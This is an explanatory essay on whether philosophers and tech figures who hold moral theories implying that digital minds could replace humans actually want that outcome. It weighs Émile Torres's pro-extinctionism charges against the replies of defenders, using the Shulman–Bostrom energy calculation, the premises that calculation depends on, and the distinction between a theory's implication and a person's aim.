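# Does a Theory That Permits Replacing Humans Show That Its Holders Want It? The Charge of Hidden Anti-Humanism

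## Digital minds, human replacement and the accusation

A digital mind is a computer system that has, or might have, experiences or interests of its own. An AI system or a detailed simulation of a human brain could be one. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, calls them "largely hypothetical" for now. Digital-minds researchers, who form a small field, publish on whether AI systems could matter morally and how people should treat them if they do.

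Some moral theories give the wellbeing of a digital mind the same weight as that of a human. With a few added assumptions about energy and numbers, such a theory can rank a world where digital minds have replaced humans above the present one. Critics, most prominently the philosopher Émile Torres, conclude that people who hold these theories want humans to be replaced. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) describes a family of views common in Silicon Valley that "aim to supplant the human species", while their adherents claim to oppose human extinction. The people Torres names include Derek Shiller, who wrote the estimate just mentioned.

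Two possible futures recur in this dispute, replacement and coexistence. In replacement, digital or posthuman beings exist and biological humans no longer do. A posthuman is a successor of ours so altered by technology that it no longer belongs to our species. In coexistence, biological humans and digital minds both continue to live.

### Why a computer might matter morally

The usual reason for concern is sentience, the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) argues that suffering is against the interests of any being that can feel it, and that we owe it to such a being to reduce its suffering where we can. This argument does not depend on what the being is made of. A being that matters for its own sake is called a moral patient, and most people think that almost all humans and many animals are moral patients.

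Some philosophers reject sentience as the test for moral standing. Leibo et al. (*Artificial Persons*, 2026) argue that AI systems with no conscious experience could still have moral standing, because they may share the higher capacities that, on one view, give humans their special dignity.

Definitions of digital minds differ, which matters when someone quotes a forecast. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, count only computer systems capable of subjective experience. They surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, whose median answers gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 50% chance that someone will have created one by 2050, and a 65% chance by 2100. The median forecast was also that, within five years of the first digital mind, all digital minds together would match the welfare capacity of a billion humans. Caviola and Saad warn that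 their sample probably overrepresents people who already take the subject seriously. Shiller instead counts any system that shows enough of five observable traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn. He projects that there could be billions of such systems by 2050, but he isn't predicting that they will feel anything.

### Where the accusation came from

In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* page spells out as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres treat the seven as one worldview. That August, Taipei Times (2023) reported Torres, a former longtermist, as saying that longtermism rested on the kind of principles people had once used to justify mass murder. In July 2025 Torres used a blunter label,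 pro-extinctionism, which Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* describes as "hiding in plain sight" inside transhumanism and longtermism. By May 2026 Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) had covered the "AI successionists", who argue that humanity should hand over the world to AI. They know the view is taboo, and to attend their symposium the Vox reporter had to agree to quote only the keynote speakers by name.

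Transhumanists favour using technology to enhance humans far beyond their present limits. Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. Successionists think AI should inherit the world from humans, even if humans die out. According to the Vox article, they regard AI as the next step in cosmic evolution.

Pro-extinctionism, in its plain sense, is the view that the disappearance of the human species would be good. Torres also applies the word to replacement by posthumans, using a distinction between two kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction happens when our species dies out, and final extinction when it also leaves no successors. Replacement is terminal extinction without final extinction, and Torres complains that many people who talk about preventing human extinction mean only the final kind.

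### The 120-to-1 calculation

The theory at issue, the impartial total view, holds that an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, whoever has it. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, gives the value of a world as N × Q, the number of individuals multiplied by their average quality of life, with no term for species. A world of 100 people at level 10 and a world of 200 people at level 5 both have a value of 1,000.

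The numbers come from *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They give a hypothetical in which the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, and they offer no measurement to support it.

If the energy that sustains one human for a month can run ten digital minds for a year, the supply that keeps one human alive can keep 120 digital minds running. The energy that sustains 8 billion humans would then support 960 billion digital minds. If every life has the same quality Q, the human world has a total value of 8 billion × Q and the digital world 960 billion × Q.

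If humans keep a share *h* of the energy and digital minds get the rest, the total is (120 − 119*h*) times that of the all-human world. With an even split it is 60.5 times as large. The total rises as *h* falls and reaches its maximum of 120 times only when *h* is zero, so a world with no humans scores higher than one with merely fewer of them. Keeping a small human share lowers the total very little, a fact that Shulman and Bostrom use when they propose a division of resources. The comparison also assumes that both worlds already exist, so it leaves out any suffering during the move from one to the other, which would count against the change.

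With 120 digital lives for every human one, the digital world stays ahead as long as each digital life is more than 1/120 as good as a human life, so the result doesn't depend on assuming equal quality. Energy isn't the only factor either. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds might get more welfare out of given resources than humans do. For instance, a mind on fast hardware might experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. They write that once such beings exist, a simple utilitarian view implies that we should hand over everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful".

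That sentence states an implication, meaning what follows from a theory together with certain facts, whether or not its holder accepts it.

### What the calculation needs

To get from the sum to "humans should be replaced", four premises have to hold:

1. Digital minds have wellbeing.
2. Wellbeing counts impartially, and it adds up.
3. Resources are scarce, and humans and digital minds contest them.
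4. No side constraint forbids the change.

A side constraint is a moral limit, such as a ban on killing, that holds even when breaking it would produce more good.

Without the first premise, the value of the digital world is 960 billion times zero, or nothing. The wellbeing must also be positive, since 120 miserable lives are worse than one good human life. The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed disagreed about whether it would be, and leaned only slightly towards expecting digital minds to fare well on balance. The non-sentient persons in Leibo et al. might have moral standing and still add nothing to a total of pleasant experience. But Shulman and Bostrom think that even a system without consciousness could have wellbeing on theories that measure it by satisfied preferences.

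The second premise joins two claims, and a person can reject either. Someone who rejects impartiality may hold that a community or a species is entitled to favour its own members, much as states favour their own citizens in welfare provision. Shulman and Bostrom take this option seriously, but they ask anyone tempted by it to consider first how people have used similar doctrines to justify oppressing other humans. They prefer to start from a principle of substrate non-discrimination, which holds that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in what they run on. This principle is much weaker than the total view, because it gives one digital mind the same moral status as one relevantly similar human but leaves open whether 120 such minds outweigh that human.

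Someone may also accept impartiality but reject ranking worlds by total wellbeing. The average view ranks worlds by average wellbeing. A critical-level view subtracts a threshold from the wellbeing in each life before adding, so a life below the threshold makes the world worse even if it is worth living. The invented scores below use a threshold of 2 and show how uses of the energy that supports one human compare under each view.

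| What the energy supports | Total view | Average view | Critical-level view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 human at wellbeing 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 120 digital minds at wellbeing 10 | 1,200 | 10 | 960 |
| 120 digital minds at wellbeing 1 | 120 | 1 | −120 |

On the average view, replacing humans with equally happy digital minds gains nothing, and replacing them with less happy ones is a loss. The critical-level view gives humans less protection. It rules out replacement when the digital lives are poor but permits it when they are good.

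Person-affecting views go further. On these views, we have no reason to add happy lives to the world at all. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, as Shulman and Bostrom give it, is that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". If nobody creates the 960 billion, nobody loses anything, but if they are created, the humans who have to make room for them lose a great deal. This is a good reply only until the digital minds exist, because they then have claims like anyone else's.

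Dropping the third premise reverses the conclusion, and the impartial total view then favours coexistence over replacement. If digital minds could run on energy that humans have no means of using, the best world would contain the one human and the 120 digital minds, and removing the human would lower the total. But this abundance may not last, because software copies itself quickly, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that populations of digital minds could grow until natural resources or something else limited them.

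The fourth premise differs from the others because removing it would not change the ranking of the two worlds. The total view by itself only ranks outcomes. The "should" comes from consequentialism, which *Elements and Types of Utilitarianism* defines as the view that one ought always to promote overall value. Many moral theories reject it. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, describe constraints as restrictions that may require a person not to maximise the good, and cite the traditional Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. Someone who accepts that teaching can grant that the digital world would contain more wellbeing and still hold that nobody may kill even one innocent human to bring it about.

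Whether a moral constraint rules out replacing humans depends on how the replacement happens. A ban on killing rules out extermination, but not a future in which people freely stop having children and the last of them dies of old age among digital minds. A ban on seizing what belongs to others, which Shulman and Bostrom mention as a common feature of non-consequentialist theories, would also forbid digital minds or their allies from taking the humans' share of the energy.

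### Four rungs

A person who follows the calculation to its conclusion has still not said what he wants to happen. There are four positions here, each a step beyond the last, and each has an example sentence.

1. The theory implies replacement. "If the impartial total view is true and the other premises hold, digital minds should replace humans."
2. A person believes that the theory implies it. "I have checked the argument, and my theory does have that consequence."
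3. The person endorses replacement, that is, judges that it should come about. "Humans ought to make way for digital minds."
4. The person aims at replacement, that is, acts to bring it about, as an end or as a means to something else. "I am building these systems so that they will take our place."

The first sentence is about a theory, and whether it is true doesn't depend on anyone holding that theory. The other three are about somebody's mind or conduct, and logic alone cannot establish them. Even the second can be false, because many people hold a moral theory without having worked out what it implies about energy budgets. Philosophers also have several ways of stopping at the second sentence, such as treating an unwelcome implication as a reason to doubt the theory.

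The vocabulary of the dispute tends to slide up the ladder. Torres (2025), in the peer-reviewed article *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, says that the most influential forms of pro-extinctionism "merely state" that our being extinct would be better than our continuing to exist, and that most pro-extinctionists forbid any route to extinction that involves killing. Pro-extinctionism in this sense is a judgement about which state of the world is better, and someone could make it without endorsing any step towards that state. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, which appeared the same month, describes the pro-extinctionist views as ones that "aim to supplant" us, which is the fourth rung. A reader who sees only the label cannot tell which of the two Torres is alleging.

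The accusation therefore depends on what evidence justifies placing a person on the next rung. Shulman and Bostrom published their derivation, so we can safely say they believe a simple utilitarian theory has this implication. Placing them, or anyone else who has written such a paper, on the third or fourth rung would take a different kind of evidence.

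## The critics' case that the theory reveals the aim

The critics who say that transhumanists and longtermists want humans replaced argue by inference to the best explanation, not from the 120-to-1 calculation. They accept the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain all the evidence taken together, as a detective does when no single clue proves who did it.

The critics' case, at its strongest, begins with a loose movement that Torres and Gebru call TESCREAL, which holds that a future full of posthumans would be vastly better than the present. Some members say outright that posthumans should replace us. Others say they oppose human extinction, but they use "humanity" broadly enough to include our successors. Torres belonged to the movement for ten years and reports having believed in this future. Companies that grew out of the movement are now trying to build artificial superintelligence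 (ASI), an AI more capable than all of humanity, which would make that future possible. Each of these facts has an innocent explanation, but the hypothesis that the movement wants posthumans to replace biological humans explains them all. On this view, members who say otherwise are being evasive or haven't thought about where their project leads.

La Nación's September 2026 column *Por qué los oligarcas tecnológicos están dispuestos a arriesgar el apocalipsis* makes a similar argument. The columnist asks why AI companies keep building a technology that people inside them warn could kill everyone. The industry usually answers that the technology is coming anyway, so responsible people should build it first. The columnist grants that this isn't absurd, but thinks it cannot explain how relaxed the industry seems about the apocalypse, and points to its leaders' dreams of escaping death and the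 limits of the Earth. This inference depends on the rival explanations being weaker. If fear of being overtaken adequately explains the companies' behaviour, their leaders may have these dreams without the dreams influencing what the companies do.

Gebru and Torres set out the case in academic form in a 2024 paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. They argue that the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the movement uses the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability". Their claim is about ideologies, and the organisation Globaia, which has published a digest of the paper, notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views described, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to them. An account of what drives a movement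 can therefore be right without showing what any particular member wants.

Torres has since made the charge more personal, calling the views of several named people "overtly pro-extinctionist" in the July 2025 article on "digital eugenics". In the same article, Torres accuses pro-extinctionists of promoting their ideology by claiming to oppose extinction. Both statements can be true if they apply to different people or audiences, so the evidence has to be assessed separately for each person.

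### What people have said outright

The charge is easiest to confirm where people state the aim openly. Derek Shiller and the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella have both argued in public for artificial successors, and *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Elon Musk calls spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software, and Musk's critics took him to be referring to humans.

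Some of the other statements are second-hand. Torres quotes the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who told Vox that he meets many people in AI who believe "it would be good to wipe out people", but Lanier names none of them in the quotation. In the same article, Torres writes that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, "contends" that digital life is the desirable next step in cosmic evolution. A year later, in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, published in The Nation, Torres wrote more cautiously that Page "has reportedly argued" this.

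Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to found the field of AI safety, said that "if sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable way" to create certain godlike beings, he "would ultimately make that trade-off". In Torres's fullest version of the quotation, Yudkowsky also specifies that the beings must "still care about each other", be aware of the world and be having fun.

Yudkowsky accepts the trade only if there is no other way to get such beings, the sacrifice reliably produces them, and they are of this particular kind. The remark is still alarming, because he grants that good enough successors could justify the death of everyone alive. It is a conditional version of the third rung on the ladder from implication to aim, since he would endorse replacement in the case he describes. To conclude that he endorses it in the actual world, we would also need to know that he thinks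 the conditions hold.

Yudkowsky thinks the opposite about the AI that companies are now building. He and Nate Soares wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI anytime soon, with anything like present methods, "would be a death sentence". Yudkowsky has said that a sane planet would shut the work down. If he is right about the danger, the sacrifice would not reliably produce the beings he cares about, so his remark gives him no reason to make that sacrifice.

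Torres shortened the quotation in The Nation, writing that Yudkowsky would "willingly" sacrifice "all of humanity" to create superintelligent AIs if this were the "only…reliable" way. Torres kept the condition but omitted the description of the beings and added the word "willingly". A reader of the short version would think that Yudkowsky would make this sacrifice for any superintelligence.

Ozy Brennan complains in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Torres's main argument leans on the movement's fondness for wild thought experiments, but not everything Torres quotes from Yudkowsky comes from one. The Nation quotes him as suggesting that in a happy future posthumans might "clear all the humans off the earth" and leave it as a park. This remark isn't about a forced trade. But the article quotes only part of a sentence and doesn't make clear whether the humans leave by becoming digital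 or are evicted. In the newsletter *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) adds another fragment, in which Yudkowsky asks whether we are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around, though the last three words are outside the quotation marks. Torres also says that Yudkowsky likened keeping biological humans in a posthuman world to deliberately having a disabled child. If that paraphrase is fair, it is better evidence of endorsement than the famous remark, since Yudkowsky would be expressing a preference about a world in which coexistence is an option.

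Torres argues that Yudkowsky's campaign against superintelligence doesn't clear him of the charge. Many pro-extinctionists, Torres writes, object strongly to being displaced by machines unrelated to us, because they want posthumans who are transformed versions of ourselves. Someone with that view would also fight the AI now being built. Yudkowsky's campaign therefore rules out the simple accusation that he is trying to have today's AI replace us, but he might still welcome a gentler replacement by better beings later on.

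The claim that Yudkowsky hides all this is harder to defend. The subtitle of Torres's October 2025 Truthdig article, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, states that Yudkowsky and Soares "hide their radical transhumanist agenda" under concern about AI safety. Yet Yudkowsky himself used the phrase "glorious transhumanist future", which Torres quotes repeatedly.

### Altman and the merge

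Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said things that point in different directions. In 2017 Altman, in *The Merge*, wrote that humans had two options. They could serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and afterwards fade away as a side branch of evolution, or they could work out how to merge with machines successfully. Fading away is the alternative he wants to avoid. (Musk's post presents being a bootloader as a success.)

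Altman is vague about what a merge would be. He says we could put electrodes in our brains or all become "really close friends with a chatbot", neither of which would end the species. But in 2016 he told The New Yorker that in the "full-on-crazy version" people upload their brains to the cloud, and added, "I'd love that". Two years later he signed up with Nectome, a startup that offers to preserve people's brains for future uploading. On this evidence, Altman would be glad to become a digital being and has taken a step towards it.

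Torres goes further in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*. According to its subtitle, Altman thinks human extinction is "a best-case scenario". Torres starts from the 2017 essay, where Altman writes that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, and that we should all want to be on one team. Torres reasons that an ASI cannot become a biological human, so humans would have to become digital to join its team. Torres then argues that digital humans would be a new species, so Altman's best case is the end of ours. But a person with electrodes in the brain could join the team and remain biological. Torres quotes Altman's list of possible merges and rejects the chatbot as not a true merge, but doesn't address the electrodes.

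In the article, Torres also stretches one of Altman's sentences. Torres writes that, according to Altman, people who choose not to merge will be "enslaved" by ASI and by the people who have merged with it. Altman told The New Yorker that any future without a merge would bring conflict, in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". He was describing a world where nobody merges, and he said either side might enslave the other. Torres also leaves out the end of the 2017 essay, where Altman says that the world should take all this more seriously and that it needs worldwide coordination.

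On 1 May 2026 Altman posted that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". In The Nation, Torres contrasts the post with the 2017 essay and treats it as reassurance for a public frightened by layoffs. Torres is probably right about the context, which weakens the post as evidence for either side, because someone who promises not to replace workers has said little about the fate of the species. The post also doesn't contradict the essay, since a person who hopes that humans will become digital can sincerely say that he doesn't want separate entities to replace them.

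So far OpenAI has put money into the modest end of Altman's list. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (January 2026) announced that the company was backing a brain-computer interface laboratory whose mission is to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". The investment is compatible with hopes of uploading, but a company that wanted only better interfaces would also make it.

Some critics infer the aim from a single offhand answer. In February 2026, when an interviewer in India asked about AI's energy use, Altman replied that a human also takes twenty years of life, and all the food eaten in that time, to become intelligent. L'ADN's *Intelligence artificielle : la Silicon Valley devient-elle anti-humaine ?* quotes the journalist Mark O'Connell, who thinks the answer revealed a clearly anti-human worldview. It may reveal a habit of comparing people with machines by the resources they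 use, but Altman was defending his industry's energy use and did not say that humans consume too much to be worth keeping.

### Who counts as human

The critics' best reason for discounting a denial is that the person making it may be using "humanity" in an unusually broad sense. Most people use the word for our species, *Homo sapiens*, but Torres says that many transhumanists and longtermists also include any posthuman descendants we may have. On that definition, being replaced by those descendants doesn't count as human extinction, so someone who promises to prevent extinction may be promising only that we will have successors.

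This matters because the audience probably assumes the ordinary meaning. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* cites a survey in which 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that advanced AI could threaten the existence of the human race. Few of them can have meant that humanity might leave no posthuman successors. In the article, Torres accuses Silicon Valley billionaires of "intentionally" muddling the subject.

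The broad usage of "humanity" does exist. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligent AI could well cause the extinction of humanity. He is less certain than they are, and one reason he gives is that such an AI might "be humanity, or at least much of what's worth preserving in humanity", and so might be our worthy descendants. He says this on a public blog, where any reader can see how he is using the word, so the broad definition doesn't by itself show an intention to deceive. To support the charge of trickery, critics would also have to show that a speaker knew the audience would take the narrow meaning and relied on it.

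Even when no one is trying to mislead, Torres's point means that "I oppose human extinction" doesn't amount to a rejection of replacement until the speaker says which sense of extinction they mean. But the statement doesn't show that the speaker wants replacement either. A woman who says that her family will not have died out as long as one grandchild is living has explained what she counts as the family's survival, but she hasn't said that she wants the grandparents gone or that she wouldn't mind. Torres overlooks this distinction in writing that, for people who use the broad definition, "our extinction wouldn't matter one bit" once posthumans exist. Some of them may well think so, but the definition doesn't commit them to that view.

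### A former member's account

Torres also draws on personal experience, writing in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) of having been an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019. Torres says the worldview described in the article "is what I believed when I was a member". It includes re-engineering humanity, creating or becoming a posthuman species, and filling the universe with digital people. According to Team Human's podcast page *Émile P. Torres*, Torres also wrote for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, and was a research assistant to the transhumanist Ray Kurzweil.

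This is first-hand evidence that at least one active member hoped for a posthuman future. It is weaker evidence on whether other members wanted biological humans to disappear, which is a different belief. Another insider, R.U. Sirius, edited the transhumanist magazine *h+* from 2007 to 2010. When he interviewed Torres for Mindplex's *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, he recalled hearing little in those years of the idea that people should be sacrificed for the future. Torres replied, "That sounds right to me." The idea may have spread later, in which case it matters when someone joined and whom they associated with.

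The testimony also stops in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed and three before ChatGPT came out. Torres now opposes the movement full time and, according to *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), is founding an institute against it. Former members often know things outsiders can't, but they also often have reasons to tell the story a certain way, so their accounts are most useful where others can check them.

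### People who have not said it

In October 2026 Torres wrote that most of the movement agrees, "some implicitly, but many explicitly", that posthumans should usurp our species. The word "implicitly" must refer to people who have never said so, and Torres's longest example is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic.

Torres quotes two passages from Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The first says that if AI compresses a century of medical progress into a few years, there is "a chance" that we also gain the ability to increase human intelligence or radically modify human biology. The second says that uploads, human minds run as software, "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Torres acknowledges Amodei's warning that uploads carry risks, but adds their own explanation in brackets, that these are risks to overcome "because transcendence is the ultimate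 end-goal". By November, in *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres had also dropped the tentative wording, saying that Amodei "writes" that ASI will enable us to do these things within three to eight years.

Neither passage says that biological humans should die out, and Torres does not claim otherwise, remarking only that Amodei "would probably never publicly say" that he thinks so. Torres then predicts that our species would not last long once posthumans ran the world, because we would be useless to them and would be using up resources that they could put to "better" purposes. The case against Amodei therefore rests on some interest in radical enhancement and Torres's forecast of where enhancement leads.

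### What could count against the charge

If critics treat a confession as proof of the charge and a denial as mere caution, nothing anyone says can count against the charge. Critics of a secretive group always face this problem, but they are sometimes right about the group. Tobacco executives, for example, made many false denials. This raises the question of how much a denial should count as evidence when some people have a motive to lie.

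Suppose we think it equally likely that a certain person does or doesn't favour replacement, and we ask them. Suppose also that people who don't favour it always say no. If those who do favour it admit it 30% of the time, a "no" lowers the probability that this person favours it from 50% to about 41% (0.7 ÷ 1.7). If they are so guarded that they admit it only 5% of the time, a "no" lowers it to about 49%. These numbers are invented, but whenever an admission would raise the probability, a denial must lower it at least a little. A denial from a very secretive person may therefore be almost worthless as evidence, but it still doesn't support the charge.

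Torres does not usually say that a denial proves guilt. But the statement in Truthdig that Altman "is a pro-extinctionist, though he's generally careful not to publicly advertise this" attributes Altman's silence to caution, when that silence should count slightly against the claim.

The critics reasonably answer that they can infer a movement's aims from how it defines its goals and from what would foreseeably happen if it reached them. Torres sets out the argument from definitions most fully in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026). In 2002 Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk", which Torres reads as meaning any event that would prevent a cosmic utopia full of digital posthumans. Researchers then took the "alignment problem" to be the problem of ensuring that an ASI doesn't cause an existential catastrophe. On this reading, an aligned ASI is one that brings about the utopia. Torres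 expects our species to die out in that utopia, and so calls the "ultimate aims" of AI safety, "as traditionally conceived", "broadly pro-extinctionist".

This argument doesn't depend on whether anyone is sincere, but one of its steps is weak. Torres first defines an existential catastrophe as an event that would *prevent* the utopia, and later as any scenario in which the utopia is *never realised*. Under the first definition, an aligned ASI only has to leave the posthuman future open, and people could decline it indefinitely. Under the second, declining it forever would be a catastrophe, so an ASI counts as aligned only if it brings that future about. The conclusion requires the second definition and the claim that humans could not survive alongside posthumans. Torres admits that some people want coexistence, but calls it totally implausible.

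If the charge is judged by how people define "humanity" and what their theory would lead to, it can turn out to be false. It would be false of someone who says "humanity" means *Homo sapiens* and that the species' survival matters for its own sake. It would be weaker if there were good reason to expect posthumans to leave humans a secure share of the world. Torres also says that people like Bostrom and Yudkowsky find it unacceptable never to develop the technologies that lead to the posthuman future, so anyone who would accept a permanent ban doesn't fit the description. Yudkowsky's position on this last test is mixed, because he wants a halt but hopes to move forward by making people smarter, which is a transhumanist project and also one that begins with humans.

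The method also leaves critics free to choose what counts as human, as Torres's treatment of the investor Peter Thiel shows. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether the human race should survive, he hesitated for a long time and then said "Yes". Torres quotes that answer but still counts Thiel's outlook among those that aim to supplant us, because Thiel wants technology to make people immortal and to change their hearts and minds. Yet Thiel also said that he would rather keep his body than become a computer program. Whether an immortal Thiel would still be human depends on where one draws the line. Torres can stretch the word "posthuman", much as transhumanists are accused of stretching "human", and a critic who defines "human" narrowly enough can describe ambitious medicine as a plan for extinction.

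The answer from definitions and results can establish that a project would probably end in replacement, whatever its supporters feel about that, but this is different from showing that they want it. Torres reintroduces a claim about intent by calling this a "two-step agenda". Torres's own position relies on a similar distinction. The Wikipedia biography *Émile P. Torres* records that Torres does not "wish to see or promote" human extinction, while holding that our extinction would not be inherently bad. Most readers would accept that as an honest description of a philosophical position.

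The overt and hidden parts of the charge are in tension. The more openly people in a group argue for replacement, the more credible a denial from one of its members is, because those who favour it have less reason to keep quiet. Torres says that "many" hold the view explicitly and that it lies near the mainstream of Silicon Valley. If so, a member risks little among colleagues by admitting to it. The head of a large company, who must consider customers and regulators, would still have reason to be guarded. An academic philosopher who has already published the 120-to-1 argument has much less reason, so the same denial is more credible from the philosopher.

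## The defenders' case that an implication is not an aim

Ozy Brennan argues in a 2024 reply to Torres in Asterisk that philosophers who publish arguments with repugnant conclusions are doing an ordinary part of their job. Moral philosophers ask whether you should tell the truth to a Nazi at the door about the Jews in your basement, or whether someone in a burning building should save one child or ten embryos. They use such cases to find where our intuitions conflict with our stated principles. Someone who says that an embryo has the same moral status as a child, but would still save the child, has found such a conflict. Nobody suspects the philosopher who invented the case of wanting embryos to die. Philosophers can use the 120-to-1 calculation in the same way, to test the principle that more wellbeing is always better.

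Brennan also argues that Torres has found "little evidence" that anyone acts on the conclusions of these thought experiments. Torres had criticised Yudkowsky for arguing that we should torture one person rather than let an astronomical number of people get dust specks in their eyes, and effective altruists for arguing that it might be right to work for an "evil" organisation and give the money away. Brennan answers that no one is in a position to put dust in that many people's eyes, and that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, has consistently told people not to take harmful jobs.

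The careers advice is good evidence, because people could have taken such jobs and the advisers told them not to. The answer about dust specks is much weaker, since someone who never had the chance to act on an argument hasn't held back from it. Replacement, which Brennan doesn't discuss, is more like the dust specks. There are no known digital minds to hand the world over to, so we can learn almost nothing about who would do it from the fact that nobody has.

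Brennan concedes that while most ethicists ignore their own philosophy outside the classroom, rationalists and effective altruists act on some of its conclusions, "and there, of course, comes the danger". This defence is therefore weakest for the people Torres accuses. How well it holds for them depends on the separate steps between a theory's implication and a person's aim. A person has to believe that the theory has the implication, then endorse the outcome, and then act to bring it about.

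### Believing what a theory implies

Nobody believes everything their beliefs entail. Suppose a man knows that the last train on Sundays leaves at midnight and that it is Sunday, but at half past twelve he is still waiting on the platform. His beliefs entail that the train has gone, but he doesn't believe that it has, because he hasn't put the two facts together.

The philosopher Robert Brandom separates the commitments a person acknowledges from those that merely follow from them. In his terms, this man is committed to the claim that the train has gone, although he doesn't acknowledge it. Brandom treats commitment in this sense as a kind of responsibility, in that a person who makes a judgement takes on the task of drawing its consequences and rejecting whatever is incompatible with it.

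This supports part of the critics' case, though less than they claim. If a philosopher asserts the impartial total view, along with the premises about wellbeing, scarce energy and the absence of side constraints, a critic can fairly tell her that she is committed to replacement and expect an answer. But she may answer by giving up one of the premises, and until she does answer, the critic doesn't know what she believes about replacement. In a passage Brennan quotes, Torres writes that we should ensure that future people exist even at the cost of harming people alive today, "or so this line of reasoning straightforwardly implies". That is a claim about what longtermists are committed to, and it could be true even if no longtermist accepts the conclusion.

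This part of the defence applies only to people who haven't worked through the argument. Many people who find the total view attractive have probably never thought about how many digital minds could run on one person's energy. Shulman and Bostrom can't claim that they haven't, because they published the derivation, and neither can anyone who has read and understood Torres's articles. Once a critic has pointed out the implication, people who hold the view have to respond to it.

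### When the implication counts against the theory

The holder can accept the implication and still reject its conclusion. Two people may agree that if the total view and the other premises are true, humans ought to make way for digital minds. One is confident of the premises and concludes that humans ought to make way. The other is more confident that humans ought not to make way, and concludes that at least one premise is false. Because both accept the conditional, finding it in a paper doesn't show which conclusion the writer draws.

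The second person's reasoning can also be put in terms of probability. If several premises together entail a conclusion, the probability that they are all true can't be higher than the probability of the conclusion. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that humans have no obligation to make way. She can be at most 10% sure that the premises are all true. If she came to the argument 60% confident in the total view and almost certain of the other premises, she has to change her mind about something.

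If she lowers her confidence in the total view, she has rejected a theory because of what it implies, and her opposition to replacement is secure. If she instead keeps the theory and decides that computers probably can't have wellbeing, her opposition depends on a factual question, and she would have to reconsider it if there were good evidence that some AI system was happy.

Some utilitarians distrust intuitions that favour our own group, and suspect that our attachment to human survival is one of them. Someone who has dismissed that attachment as prejudice can't consistently use it as evidence against the total view. Accepting the implication is a more natural next step for them, and a critic has better reason to ask whether they have taken it.

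Philosophers can also leave the matter open. According to some arguments, a minute chance of preventing extinction could justify killing four people. Brennan says that philosophers in these movements generally regard such arguments as unwelcome paradoxes and look for a solid way to refute them. Brennan's example is Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's paper "A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous ...". Someone who publishes a paradox believes that several attractive claims lead to an unacceptable conclusion, and may not yet know which claim to give up.

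### A better world and a duty to bring it about

Someone who holds the total view and accepts that the digital world would be better need not conclude that anybody ought to create it, because the total view only ranks outcomes. For example, suppose a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy visitor for their organs. Most people who agree that it would be better for five people to live than one still think the surgeon must not kill the visitor.

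Torres asks, in a passage that Brennan quotes, "what exactly is off the table" if the end justifies the means and the end is paradise. Someone who accepts a side constraint against killing can answer that killing is off the table, however good the paradise. The question is a problem only for people who think that a good enough end justifies any means. Some consequentialists do, at least in principle, and they can't use this part of the defence, because their theory requires replacement if they judge that it would be best, all things considered.

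A ban on killing doesn't rule out a peaceful replacement in which people stop having children. But many moral theories also allow us to do less good than we could. A couple may raise a child even if the money would do more good elsewhere, and a person may keep a kidney that a stranger needs. Under such a theory, humans may go on having children and using the Earth's energy even if digital minds would get more out of it. Someone can therefore believe that a world of digital minds would be better and still hold that present and future humans have every right to refuse it.

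This distinction is better at ruling out an aim than a wish. An heir may believe that the family money would do more good in her hands and be unable to imagine poisoning her uncle, yet still hope that he dies. Similarly, a person who thinks that the world would be better without humans, but that nobody may remove them, has some reason to be pleased if they disappear without anyone doing wrong. Torres's charge of pro-extinctionism, in the sense of a judgement about which world is better, still applies to this person, but the accusation of trying to supplant us does not.

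### Deciding without the theory

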